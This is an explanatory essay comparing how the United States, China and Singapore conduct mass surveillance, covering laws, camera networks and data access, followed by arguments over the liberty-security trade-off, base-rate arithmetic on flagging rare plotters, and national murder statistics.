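# Mass surveillance in the United States, China and Singapore: does it trade freedom for safety?

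## How the United States, China and Singapore monitor their populations

Mass surveillance is the monitoring of all or a large part of a population without prior suspicion of the individuals watched. Governments usually justify it as a trade of some freedom for safety. It is unclear whether surveillance makes anyone safer and, if it does, whether the public or the officials in charge benefit. The United States, China and Singapore make a good test because all three governments collect a great deal of information about people they suspect of nothing, under very different legal systems.

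Targeted surveillance is the monitoring of chosen people because of a specific suspicion. For example, police might wiretap a suspected smuggler with a judge's approval. A roadside camera that photographs every passing car is mass surveillance, even if no officer ever looks at most of the pictures. Bulk collection means gathering communications or records in volume, most of them about people who are not suspects. The records are often metadata, which is data about a communication, such as who called whom and when, but not what they said. Metadata can still reveal a lot, since calls to a cancer clinic or a divorce lawyer can suggest that the caller is ill or ending a marriage.

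In practice, mass and targeted surveillance overlap. When an officer looks up one licence plate, the search is targeted, but it works only because cameras have already recorded everyone else's plates. Much of the disagreement over whether a system counts as "mass" surveillance arises because governments tend to talk about the search, while their critics talk about the collection. So for each country it helps to ask what the state collects, who holds the data, which law permits the collection, and who can stop it.

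### The United States

In the United States, intelligence agencies, local police, immigration authorities and private companies each hold part of the surveillance data, under different rules.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 governs spying for foreign intelligence inside the United States. Ordinarily, the government must apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which has eleven federal judges, and show probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Orders of this type do not permit bulk collection, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

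Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, works in three steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence first write a certification that sets out how agencies will choose targets and how they will handle and search what they collect. The FISA court reviews these procedures, without ruling on each target, and can approve them for up to a year. The agencies then direct communications companies to help them collect the messages of non-Americans whom they reasonably believe to be abroad.

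US intelligence agencies had an estimated 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, a fifth more than the 291,824 in 2024. A target can be one person or a whole group. The figure excludes people who wrote to a target. Some of them are Americans, and their messages are stored in the same database, which analysts can search by an American's name or email address without a warrant. The FBI used 7,413 such search terms in 2025, up from 5,518 the year before, and the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used 7,724. According to ODNI, since a 2024 reform FBI staff must justify each of these searches in writing and get a supervisor or lawyer to approve it beforehand, and the Justice Department audits every one within 180 days.

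The same reform also added drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence, and in April 2025 the court approved a certification for that purpose. It extended the duty to cooperate to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants.

Section 702 seems best described as targeted surveillance that also collects other communications in bulk. Analysts choose each target, but they choose hundreds of thousands, and they need only expect foreign intelligence from a target, without suspecting a crime. The section lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that collection continues until March 2027 under the court's last yearly approval.

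Agencies can also buy data. Phone apps and advertising networks pass location and other personal details to data brokers, which sell them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. Several federal agencies have since bought location data from brokers without a warrant, arguing that a purchase on the open market is not a search. In a declassified report released in June 2023, advisers to the Director of National Intelligence acknowledged that the data on sale covers nearly everyone and that much of it is as sensitive as information that once required targeted collection. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to stop such purchases, but the Senate did not take it up. No judge reviews the purchases in advance, so the main limits are agencies'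 own policies and budgets.

American police have used automatic licence plate readers, cameras that record vehicles' plates with the time and place, since the late 1990s, according to *Statement of Chad A. Marlow* (Marlow, 2026), a civil liberties lawyer's testimony to a Senate subcommittee for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Marlow attributes their recent spread to venture capital and artificial intelligence. Much of that spread is due to Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that links the cameras of different police forces into a network they can all search. Flock started in 2017 by selling to homeowners' associations. Its customers include 7,000 of the country's more than 17,000 police agencies, according to an undated article from ASIS International, a professional body for security managers. The cameras also record a car's model, colour and bumper stickers, and police can search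 the results without a warrant, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in August.

Every count of Flock's plate readers comes either from the company or from volunteers. Flock told the *Washington Post* in August 2026 that it ran more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities and logged about 20 billion scans a month, according to a tracker kept by Young Americans for Liberty, which campaigns against the cameras. SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* reports that on 20 August 2026 two crowdsourced maps listed 132,225 and 133,607 plate readers of all makes, around 110,000 of them Flock's. The maps are estimates and probably miss some cameras, but their Flock count is close to the company's. The US has somewhat under 300 million registered vehicles, so 20 billion scans a month would average about 70 per vehicle. The scans must be very unevenly distributed, since a commuter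 in a city full of cameras will be scanned far more often than a farmer.

Flock stores this data and says that its customers own it, but ownership has not always let them control who can see it. The City of Berkeley (2026), in advice on surveillance technology from its police oversight board, cites nearby Mountain View, where police discovered early in 2026 that Flock had switched on a "nationwide" setting that opened the city's data to federal agencies, including the Air Force. The board also warned that, under Berkeley's own contract, Flock could pass the city's data to any company that bought it, and the city could not object.

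After a summer of complaints, Flock announced new rules on 13 August 2026. The standard storage period falls from 30 days to seven, officers must enter a case code before searching, and each police force can choose which types of offence outsiders may search its data for, so a city can block immigration searches. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) quotes the ACLU, which cautiously welcomed the shorter storage period, and a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, who called the package "window dressing" because police would still decide for themselves whom to look up.

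A federal judge has now taken up that objection. In May 2026 a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, followed a car for no apparent reason except its California plate, and searched the plate on Flock without a warrant. He then stopped the driver, ostensibly over a lane change. On 1 October 2026 Judge Sara Hill ruled that the search had violated the driver's Fourth Amendment rights (the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches) and threw out the evidence. Hill called the network "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance", according to Bot Mutiny's *Federal Judge Rules a Deputy's Warrantless Flock Search Was Unconstitutional* (2026), which draws on reporting by the news site 404 Media. The ruling does not bind other courts. Flock expects a higher court to overturn it, according to Constantin's *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (2026).

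Elected bodies can also act. By 10 November 2026, members of Congress from both parties were backing at least nine bills to regulate plate readers, according to Focal News' *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026). Local pressure has been more effective so far. Between January and mid-August 2026, more than 50 local agencies or jurisdictions cancelled, suspended or turned down contracts, or switched their cameras off, according to a campaign group's tally that Rankin and Lauer cite. A city council that dislikes the system can stop paying for it, a form of control over police cameras that residents of China and Singapore do not have.

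Immigration enforcement has brought many of these sources together. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people without legal status, gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a platform that combines records to help officers choose people to deport and track them. That year ICE also made agreements to use tax records and data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and its officers began using a phone app that identifies people by their faces. Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026) includes ICE among its examples of the authoritarian use of spyware, software that secretly reads a person's phone.

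Most people in the tax and health databases are citizens or legal residents, who gave their details to pay tax or see a doctor. Federal judges blocked parts of the tax and health data sharing in 2025, but only after the agencies had made their agreements. Checks on surveillance in the United States mostly depend on somebody finding out about a practice and having the means to sue.

### China

Surveillance in China starts with the resident identity card, which citizens must have from the age of 16 and which carries a number that stays the same for life. The police issue the cards and have added fingerprints to new ones since the government amended the law in 2011. People need the card to board a train, check into a hotel, open a bank account or buy a SIM card, and since December 2019 phone companies have also scanned the faces of SIM card buyers. Online services must check who their users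 are, and from September 2017 anyone who had not registered under a real name could no longer post on Weibo, the country's main microblogging site. A phone signal, a train journey and an online comment can therefore all be linked directly to the same identity number.

Two programmes account for much of China's camera network. The government began Skynet in 2005 and disclosed it in 2013, when it had over 20 million cameras, mainly in cities. Sharp Eyes, which began in 2015, extends coverage to villages and small towns and connects cameras that belong to local bodies and businesses to the police network. Its name comes from a Mao-era slogan about the sharp eyes of the masses, and in some pilot areas residents could watch the feeds at home and report what they saw. A 2015 plan called for a national network by 2020 that would be everywhere, fully connected, always on and fully controllable.

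Nobody outside the government knows how many surveillance cameras China has, so every national total is an estimate. One put the Skynet system at 200 million cameras in 2019. The market research firm IHS Markit estimated 415.8 million cameras of all kinds at the end of that year, more than half the world's total. A less well-supported figure of over 700 million, or one for every two people, has circulated since August 2023. The first two estimates probably differ because they count different things. The IHS Markit total includes cameras over shop tills, for example, which may never send images to the police. None of these figures shows how many cameras officers watch or how many use facial recognition software.

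The cameras are useful to the police because they are linked to other data. Provincial and city forces have built platforms, often called "police clouds", that join identity records to hotel stays, travel, household registration and camera sightings. Officers can follow people on official watch lists, which include former prisoners and drug users as well as people who petition the government with complaints. The most far-reaching known platform is in Xinjiang, where the state has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a large scale. Since 2026 local governments have been replacing older equipment with cameras and software that let staff search footage with a written description.

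China also relies heavily on people to monitor its population. Cities and towns divide neighbourhoods into small cells, and "grid" staff visit the households in their cell, record who lives there and report disputes, strangers and signs of trouble. They also do ordinary welfare work, such as checking on elderly residents, and can do both in one visit. The political scientist Minxin Pei, whose account is the subject of The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), stresses that the formal security force is small for the country's size. China has about 2 million uniformed police and probably about 100,000 agents in its domestic security agency. East Germany's Stasi employed 91,000 full-time officers, or 0.6 percent of the population, and the same ratio would give China 8.4 million. In Pei's account, informants and the Communist Party's ability to coordinate them make up the difference.

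Companies in China hold much of the data, and the state can get it. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months and to help the police and security services, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. The National Endowment for Democracy (NED, 2025), a foundation that the US government funds to support democracy abroad, concludes that these laws in effect guarantee the authorities access to commercial data. NED is an interested party, but a disclosure by Chinese officials supports its conclusion. In 2018 a party disciplinary office in the city of Chaohu said it had recovered a suspect's deleted conversations on WeChat, the country's dominant messaging app.

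China has privacy laws, and people sometimes win cases under them. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets individuals sue companies that misuse their data. In a case that ended the same year, a law professor in Hangzhou sued a wildlife park over its face scans, and the court ordered the park to delete the professor's facial data. On paper, the 2021 law also covers state bodies, but it allows them to process personal data for their legal duties and to skip notifying people when notice would interfere with those duties, as it usually would in police work.

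The Communist Party would block a court that tried to go further. At every level of government, a party committee for political and legal affairs coordinates surveillance and oversees the police, prosecutors and courts. Pei regards this body as the distinctive feature of the Chinese system and says other dictatorships, including the former communist states, had nothing like it. In January 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, told judges to resist the "Western" idea of judicial independence. The power to stop surveillance in China therefore lies with the party leadership, which sometimes restrains local officials or companies, but no institution outside the party can restrain the party itself.

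### Singapore

Singapore's police cameras are easier to count because a minister reports the number to Parliament. PolCam, the Singapore Police Force's camera network in housing estates and public places, began in 2012 in the public housing blocks where most residents live. On 9 September 2026, K Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs, said that the police had more than 100,000 PolCams and planned to have over 200,000 by the mid-2030s, in private and public estates, town centres, industrial estates, parks and transport hubs. Singapore had about 6.1 million people in 2025, so the present figure is roughly one police camera for every 60 people.

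Other agencies also have cameras, such as those used against littering and traffic offences, and the government does not keep a total count. The minister says in *Data on Government surveillance and enforcement camera deployment* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026), a reply to a parliamentary question, that agencies can already use each other's footage "when the need arises". The government also tested lampposts as a shared mount for every agency's sensors, in a project that ended in 2023. It judged a large roll-out impractical because mobile sensors did the job for less. The question was about duplicate hardware, vendor costs and street clutter, and neither the member of Parliament who asked it nor the minister mentioned privacy.

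Singapore's identity system looks more like China's than America's. Residents register for a national identity card at 15, and phone shops record a buyer's identity before they sell a SIM card. These requirements alone do not make a system authoritarian, since a number of European democracies have them too. The rules on who may access the data matter more.

Singapore's rules favour the police. Under the Criminal Procedure Code, an officer investigating an arrestable offence (one for which police can arrest without a warrant) may inspect any computer that the officer reasonably suspects is connected with it. A police sergeant can order a person or company to hand over documents needed for an investigation. With the public prosecutor's authorisation, police can also require someone to decrypt data. None of these steps requires a judge's prior approval. In the United States, police generally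 need a warrant to search a suspect's phone. This difference affects ordinary criminal cases more than spying.

Singapore's main data protection law, the Personal Data Protection Act of 2012, does little to limit state surveillance because it binds companies and exempts public agencies. Agencies instead follow the Public Sector (Governance) Act of 2018 and the government's internal rules. The 2018 act lets ministers direct agencies to share data with one another, and it makes unauthorised disclosure or misuse of data by officials a crime punishable by prison. The government justifies the separate rules by saying that citizens expect its departments to work as one but do not expect this of unrelated companies. This is a fair argument for sharing a change of address, but a weaker one for giving police access to data that people provided for another purpose. The regulator that enforces the 2012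 act has no authority over that access.

Singapore's courts have a strong reputation in commercial and ordinary criminal cases, but the constitution contains no express right to privacy, so a resident who objected to PolCam would have little legal basis for a challenge. Parliament can restrict surveillance, and in 2021 it limited police use of data from the TraceTogether contact-tracing programme after a public outcry. But the People's Action Party has governed since 1959 and won 87 of the 97 elected seats in May 2025. In practice, the restraint on surveillance comes from inside the government, through professional rules, criminal penalties for individual officials, and ministers' wish to keep the trust of voters who could, at least in principle, remove them.

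### One spectrum, or three arrangements

Lei and Lin compare how governments use surveillance and place them along a spectrum, with China at one end and Singapore in the middle. That order seems right if the spectrum measures how tightly the state's access to data is limited. China's Communist Party answers to no outside body. Singapore's government works through published statutes and faces elections, which is partly why political scientists often class the country as a hybrid regime, part democratic and part authoritarian. The United States would then be farther from China than Singapore is, because American judges can throw out evidence, Congress can let a surveillance power expire, and a town can cancel its cameras.

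A ranking by amount of data would place the United States much closer to China. American agencies can buy location records on the open market, and one company records licence plates some 20 billion times a month. Firms gathered much of this data because it was profitable, before any official asked for it. Singaporeans live near more police cameras than Americans do and have fewer ways to object in court, but their state's data holdings are in some respects easier to describe because the police run the main camera network themselves.

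Mass surveillance in the United States, China and Singapore differs in kind as well as degree. American surveillance is scattered and commercial, and its limits depend on lawsuits and local politics. In China, the ruling party uses the data and also supervises the courts. Singapore has a compact state with wide legal powers that largely polices itself. Applying evidence from one country to another therefore requires care. For example, a camera study from a city where courts exclude unlawful evidence is a poor guide to how the same cameras are used where courts admit it, and vice versa.

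| | United States | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the state collects** | Foreigners' messages and those of Americans they talk to (349,823 targets, 2025, estimate); broker data; plate scans (over 120,000 Flock cameras, company figure, August 2026); tax and health records for immigration enforcement | Identity, phone, travel and online records; camera footage (415.8 million cameras of all kinds, end of 2019, estimate; over 700 million, August 2023, weaker estimate); reports from grid staff | Identity and phone records; footage from more than 100,000 PolCams (September 2026; over 200,000 planned by the mid-2030s); other agencies' cameras, with no total count |
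| **Who holds it** | Federal agencies, local police, Flock, data brokers | Police platforms, local governments, companies that must assist the state | Police and other public agencies, which can share it |
| **Which law permits it** | FISA, including Section 702 (lapsed June 2026; collection continues to March 2027); no federal statute specific to plate readers | Cybersecurity Law (2016), National Intelligence Law (2017), broad exceptions in the 2021 privacy law | Criminal Procedure Code; Public Sector (Governance) Act (2018); public agencies exempt from the 2012 data protection act |
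| **Who can stop it** | Judges, Congress, city councils, sometimes the company | The party leadership | Ministers and Parliament; courts only at the margins |

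## Arguments for and against the idea of a trade-off

Some legal scholars and philosophers agree with governments that surveillance trades freedom for safety, and others think that description is wrong. They disagree partly about values, such as how much privacy is worth, and partly about whether surveillance makes people safer, since there is no trade if it doesn't.

### The frontier

The American law professors Posner and Vermeule (2007) defended the idea of a trade-off in *Terror in the Balance*. They argued that governments need wide latitude to restrict liberties in emergencies, such as the period after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

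Their model is a graph like the guns-and-butter graph taught in introductory economics, with liberty on the horizontal axis and security on the vertical axis. Each point represents a set of policies a government could adopt. Money, technology and the threats a country faces limit which combinations of liberty and security it can achieve. The edge of the achievable area is the security-liberty frontier, a curve that slopes down from full security with no liberty to full liberty with no security. A country on the curve can gain more of one only by giving up some of the other.

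A country inside the curve can become safer without losing freedom. Suppose it scores 50 for liberty and 50 for security, and the best policies open to it would raise security to 70 at the same level of liberty. For example, its police force may collect so many reports on harmless people that officers overlook the serious ones. Dropping the useless reports and moving the officers to known suspects would improve both privacy and safety. *The Social Cost Frontier* (Blackman, 2011), a law professor's commentary on the model, notes that Posner and Vermeule's own graph includes points inside the curve. Posner and Vermeule also concede that liberty and security can sometimes be complements, so that more of one brings more of the other.

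The curve also does not determine which point on it is best. Posner and Vermeule leave that choice to "the values or preferences of the people in the relevant society", so two countries with the same curve could sensibly choose different points. The slope of the curve is the amount of liberty a society must give up for the next bit of security, and it may change abruptly. *On trading off security and liberty* (2011), a blog reply to Vermeule, suggests that at some point, perhaps when a government begins to monitor its own citizens without warrants, a very small gain in security could require a drastic loss of liberty.

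Posner and Vermeule then make a much stronger claim, in passages reprinted in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), that a "rational and well-functioning government" will already be on the frontier when an emergency strikes. They mean a government that makes no systematic errors of judgment, tries to maximise the welfare of the whole population, and is as willing to restore liberty after an emergency as to cut it at the start. They argue that judges should almost always defer to officials in an emergency because officials know more about security.

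The frontier and the claim about governments are separate ideas, and critics often attack one while defenders answer for the other. Vermeule (2014) argues in *Security and Liberty* that saying a country is not at the frontier does not refute the thesis, which "should be common ground". That seems right, but only because the thesis is close to true by definition. At the frontier, neither security nor liberty can increase without reducing the other. The graph cannot show whether a particular surveillance programme improves safety, which is a factual question. In *Trading liberty for security*, a short reflection on the 15th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, Vermeule (2016) did make a factual claim. He wrote that American law had exchanged "some liberty for greater gains in security", which needs evidence of the gains.

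The 2011 blog reply also points out that the evidence is hard to get, because nobody can easily tell whether a country has reached its frontier, the point where more safety requires less liberty. The reply concludes that people should therefore lean towards keeping the liberties they have. Uncertainty alone does not justify that conclusion, since the unmeasured benefit of surveillance could be large. But uncertainty does weaken the case for deferring to officials who cannot show that their country has reached the frontier.

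Posner and Vermeule answer the charge that officials panic by arguing that fear can also overcome inertia, and that judges panic too. They also find no evidence in the history of American security policy that emergency powers work like a ratchet, tightening in a crisis and never loosening. The record is more mixed. Congress passed FISA in 1978, after a Senate inquiry exposed decades of political spying, and ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015. But the phone programme had by then run for about 14 years, and the government officially confirmed it only after the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. In both cases the government loosened its powers after exposure, rather than as soon as the threat receded.

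### Safety as a freedom

Singapore's government treats safety as a freedom in its own right. In *Parliamentary Debate on the Motion Commemorating 200 Years of the Singapore Police*, Shanmugam (2021) called it "a fundamental human right" to walk anywhere at any time of day or night without fear. He cited a Gallup survey in which 97 percent of Singapore residents felt safe walking alone in their neighbourhoods at night, against 69 percent worldwide. *Home Team National Day Observance Ceremony 2025* (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2025) gives figures of 94 and 71 percent from the 2024 edition. These surveys do not measure how much cameras contribute to residents' feeling of safety.

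On this view, a police camera takes very little away from anyone. Shanmugam compared it to an eye-witness who is always present and never misremembers. The comparison works for one camera at a crime scene but fits a network less well, because a witness sees one street on one evening and forgets most of it. With footage from 100,000 cameras, an officer could reconstruct where someone went over many days, as far back as the police keep the recordings.

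In *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, Waldron (2009) considers a more general version of the same argument, drawing on the philosopher Henry Shue: that security is a precondition for enjoying any right at all. The right to vote or worship is worth little to someone who can be beaten up for using it. This is a strong reason for governments to provide a good deal of physical security, but a weaker reason for each further increase, because a person who already walks home without fear gains little freedom from another 100,000 cameras. Shue also counted some liberties, including freedom of movement, among the basic rights, so the argument does not put security above liberty in general.

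The Chinese government makes a similar claim. In a March 2019 white paper on Xinjiang, it described its campaign against terrorism and extremism as protecting people's rights to life, health and development. However, China's National Security Law of 2015 also uses "security" to mean the security of the state's hold on political power, which comes first in its definition of national security. The law names the people's security as the purpose of security work and political security as its basis.

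Regime security means protecting those in power from challenge, while public safety means protecting ordinary people from crime and attack. The economist Mark Harrison, who has studied the KGB in Soviet Lithuania, draws a similar distinction between a police state, where surveillance protects the rulers from competition, and a free society, where it should protect the way people live, including their privacy. Writing in 2014, he thought that Western countries had pervasive surveillance but did not, as far as anyone knew, use it to frighten large numbers of people out of lawful politics.

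The distinction makes the frontier harder to apply. If the vertical axis measures the rulers' security, a country can move up the graph while its residents lose liberty and become no safer from robbery or bombs. The political scientist Xu Xu offers a theory of how this can happen, in which digital surveillance helps rulers identify their opponents, so they can repress those people and spend less on keeping everyone else content. The same camera can protect both rulers and residents, so a government's stated purpose is weak evidence of whose safety the camera serves.

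### Surveillance against future weapons

The most radical argument for mass surveillance is that a future invention could make it necessary. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Scientists could not keep the method secret for long, because others would rediscover it, and no government could remove glass and metal from everyday life. Punishment would deter most people, but a few would destroy a city whatever happened to them. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million falls into this group, which would be more than 330 people in a country of 330 million. The authorities would have to stop every one of them in time, and Bostrom argues that they could do this only by watching everybody.

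Bostrom sketches such a system and calls it the "High-tech Panopticon", after a prison design that let a guard see every inmate. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious. Bostrom estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the whole world could have it for less than 1 percent of global output. Governments would need years to build the system, while a dangerous discovery might spread within days. Bostrom therefore considers whether governments should build the capacity in advance and hold most of it in reserve.

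Bostrom gives no overall judgment on whether to build such a system. He leaves open whether such an invention will ever arrive, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it will not. He warns that the same tools could help despotic governments protect themselves from rebellion. His argument supports only a capacity to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, not the tracking of protesters or petty offenders. He also describes more targeted protection, such as having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA for laboratories instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to anyone. That would cover only some dangers, but it would leave most people unmonitored.

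### Who pays, and for what

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, objected in a 2003 article to the image of a balance between liberty and security. He argued that people who say "we" must give up some liberty rarely give up much of their own, and that more often a majority gains some security while a minority loses liberty. If one policy takes one unit of liberty from each of 100 people and another takes 50 units from each of two people, total liberty falls by the same amount. Yet many people would accept the first policy and reject the second as unjust, even if they were not one of the two. Waldron also pointed out that a state with more power to stop terrorists has more power to harm everyone else, so losing liberty can itself make people less secure.

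His later essay *Safety and Security* examines what people mean by "security" when they talk about balancing it against freedom. It could mean a lower risk of death, freedom from fear, or protection for a whole way of life. Surveillance could improve one of these while worsening another, and the effects could differ between people.

Posner and Vermeule anticipate part of this objection, replying that majorities could just as easily impose too much liberty on minorities as too much security. That is possible in principle, but it is a weak answer for the surveillance discussed here. The foreigners whose messages US agencies collect under Section 702 and the immigrants whom ICE traces through tax records cannot vote in American elections, so elected officials have little reason to consider what they lose.

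In *Nothing to Hide*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2011) argues that people usually compare surveillance with no surveillance, when the realistic choice is often between surveillance with oversight and surveillance without it. He writes that protecting privacy "merely demands oversight and regulation". On this view, a person can object to warrantless searches without opposing searches in general, and the right question is how much the warrant requirement reduces safety.

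Solove also objects to treating privacy as one person's interest and security as everybody's, because privacy then usually loses. He thinks society as a whole benefits from privacy. Blackman's version of the frontier makes the division Solove objects to, with "individual liberty" on one axis and "collective safety" on the other. Solove accepts that privacy and security can conflict, despite his book's subtitle, *The False Tradeoff between Privacy and Security*. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *If You've Got Nothing to Hide, You've Got Nothing to Fear*, he called for "real balancing" with proper scrutiny. His disagreement with Vermeule is therefore largely about how far governments are from the frontier.

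Others say that nobody has weighed the costs of mass surveillance against its benefits. Schneier and Cohn (2026) argue in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* that US security agencies have never published a full analysis of what it costs and achieves, including what the same money and staff could have done elsewhere. They add that the agencies have not shown that it stopped attacks they could not have stopped otherwise. They also say that police and their suppliers rely on anecdotes and dubious figures. For example, Flock counts a police search that finds a match in its database as a solved crime.

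Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Cindy Cohn, a lawyer who long led the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, both approach the question as campaigners. The lack of an analysis does not prove that surveillance has no benefit, and agencies have some reason to hide successes that would reveal their methods. But they could show the evidence to officials with security clearance, as they have done in reviews of bulk collection, and a government that asks people to give something up should know roughly what they get in return.

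### Warrants, courts and audits

An intermediate position is that how much liberty a country must give up for safety depends on its institutions. A warrant requirement makes an officer give reasons before seeing the results, which should filter out searches made from curiosity or prejudice. An audit can catch misuse afterwards without delaying an urgent search. If such rules prevent mostly useless searches, a country gains liberty with little or no loss of safety. Sagar's *Who Holds the Balance* describes proposals from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who worries that fear distorts public decisions. They include cost-benefit analysis, formal approval by the legislature, and courts that are sceptical of restrictions aimed at specific groups.

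Benjamin Franklin's line about people who give up essential liberty for a little temporary safety fits this position better than most people who quote it realise. Lawfare's *Against a Crude Balance* traces it to a 1755 letter written during a dispute between the Pennsylvania Assembly and the colony's governor over taxing land to pay for defence. Franklin was defending the elected Assembly's power to raise money for security.

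Singapore's government disputes the claim that such checks have few drawbacks. In the 2021 debate Shanmugam warned against turning police investigations into "a series of technical hurdles". He drew on the American scholar Herbert Packer, who in 1964 contrasted a "due process" model of criminal justice, built around the rights of the accused, with a "crime control" model built around catching offenders. Singapore moved towards the crime control model in 1976. Its courts can now count it against defendants if they raise a defence at trial that they did not mention to the police. Chan Sek Keong, a former chief justice whom Shanmugam quoted, credited these changes and better policing with reducing crime, though he admitted that this might sound simplistic. Singapore also changed in many other ways after 1976, so the fall in crime alone cannot establish how much the legal changes contributed.

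In the same debate, opposition member Sylvia Lim argued in her speech, *Motion on Commemorating 200 Years Of The Singapore Police Force*, that safety is not the only measure of good policing. This disagreement is partly about values. Even a legal check that reduces safety somewhat may be worth having, because it protects innocent suspects.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

Part of the dispute can be worked out without data about any country. Suppose a government searches a population of 330 million for 3,000 people who are plotting attacks. The base rate, meaning the share of the population who are plotters, is one in 110,000. If the software flags 99 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, it will flag 2,970 plotters and about 3.3 million innocent people. Fewer than one in a thousand of those flagged would be plotters.

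The general formula is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the base rate, *s* is the share of plotters the system catches, and *f* is the share of innocent people it flags by mistake. The mistakes, called false positives, matter far more than the catches when *p* is tiny. Raising *s* from 99 to 100 percent adds just 30 plotters, whereas lowering *f* changes the result completely:

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number of innocent people flagged | Plotters flagged | Plotters as a share of all flagged |
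|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,300,000 | 2,970 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 330,000 | 2,970 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 33,000 | 2,970 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 3,300 | 2,970 | 47% |

A flag is about as likely to be right as wrong only if the system makes mistakes about as rarely as plotters occur. The workload is also a problem. Spending eight hours on each person flagged at the 1 percent rate would take investigators about 26 million hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 15,500 people. The FBI had 12,705 agents in 2008, according to Solove's history of American surveillance.

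Bostrom suggests that after attacks had destroyed a few cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A system with a 1 percent error rate would flag about 1,100 innocent people for every plotter. It would also miss 30 plotters, and if each of them could destroy a city, catching the other 99 percent would still allow a catastrophe. A system to prevent such attacks would have to catch almost every plotter while flagging very few innocent people.

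The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out most of what investigators do with a flag. A false positive does much less harm if it leads to a second look at a file than if it leads to a dawn raid. Investigators can also rank leads by score and look only at the highest. A stricter setting might catch just 30 percent of the plotters but flag only 330 innocent people, so about three-quarters of those flagged would be plotters. Investigators could also run a second test on everyone flagged. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, the share of plotters would rise from 0.09 percent of those flagged once to about 8 percent of those flagged twice. The mistakes would probably be related, though, because a journalist who reads extremist websites for work may look suspicious to both tests.

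Starting with known suspects raises the base rate. Suppose the police trace 10,000 contacts of known plotters and 50 of them are plotters too. The original 99 percent system would then flag about 50 plotters and 100 innocent people, so a third of its flags would be correct. This search is targeted, and bulk records help only if they reveal contacts that the police could not have found by asking phone companies about the suspects alone. Solving a crime after it has happened is also different. Shanmugam described an armed robbery in April 2021 that police solved within five hours with the help of cameras and other methods. The arithmetic of rare plotters hardly applied, because the police already knew that a crime had taken place and where to start looking.

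### What each position predicts

If Posner and Vermeule are right about governments as well as about the graph, crime or terrorism should fall as surveillance grows, limits on surveillance should measurably reduce safety, and officials should give up powers when threats fade. If Shanmugam is right, cameras should also make residents feel freer to go out. Bostrom's argument implies little about present crime rates, but if well-funded systems missed the few people they exist to find over a long period, that would be a reason to doubt that monitoring could ever be reliable enough.

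If Schneier and Cohn are right, independent reviews will find that surveillance achieved less than claimed, and that targeted methods usually did the same job or could have done it. If Waldron's objection holds, minorities, foreigners and political opponents will suffer most of the harm, even where the public gains some safety. On the institutional view, which Solove largely shares, the same technology should do less harm where outsiders can inspect its use, without a noticeable rise in crime. If surveillance mainly helps keep the regime in power, we would expect it to have a clearer effect on protest than on crime, and governments to spend more on it where they fear unrest than where residents face the most danger.

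## Crime figures and field studies of surveillance cameras

Governments that defend surveillance cameras usually cite low crime rates and the number of cases the cameras have helped solve. Neither figure shows how much crime there would have been without the cameras. Some researchers have tried to find out by comparing places that got cameras with similar places that did not. Most found that cameras prevent some theft and little or no violence.

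### National crime rates

Murder is the easiest crime to compare between countries, because police learn of most murders and legal definitions are fairly similar. The American rate in 2025 was 4.1 per 100,000 people, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). Singapore had seven murders that year, or about 0.11 per 100,000, according to Mothership's *Rape cases in S'pore up by around 20%, theft & voyeurism down* (2026). China's police reported a rate of 0.46 for 2023, and Japan's has been about 0.2 in recent years. On the official figures, an American is roughly nine times as likely to be murdered as someone in China, and about 36 times as likely as someone in Singapore. Singapore has so few murders that a handful of cases can change its rate sharply. The 30 percent fall from 2024 to 2025 was a drop from ten murders to seven.

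China and Singapore have the largest state camera networks for their size and much less murder than the United States, but Japan's low murder rate makes it hard to credit the cameras. Japan's rate is less than half of China's and close to Singapore's, although its police have nothing on the scale of China's Skynet or Singapore's PolCam. Japanese police read number plates on main roads, but most of the country's cameras belong to shops, railways and shopping streets.

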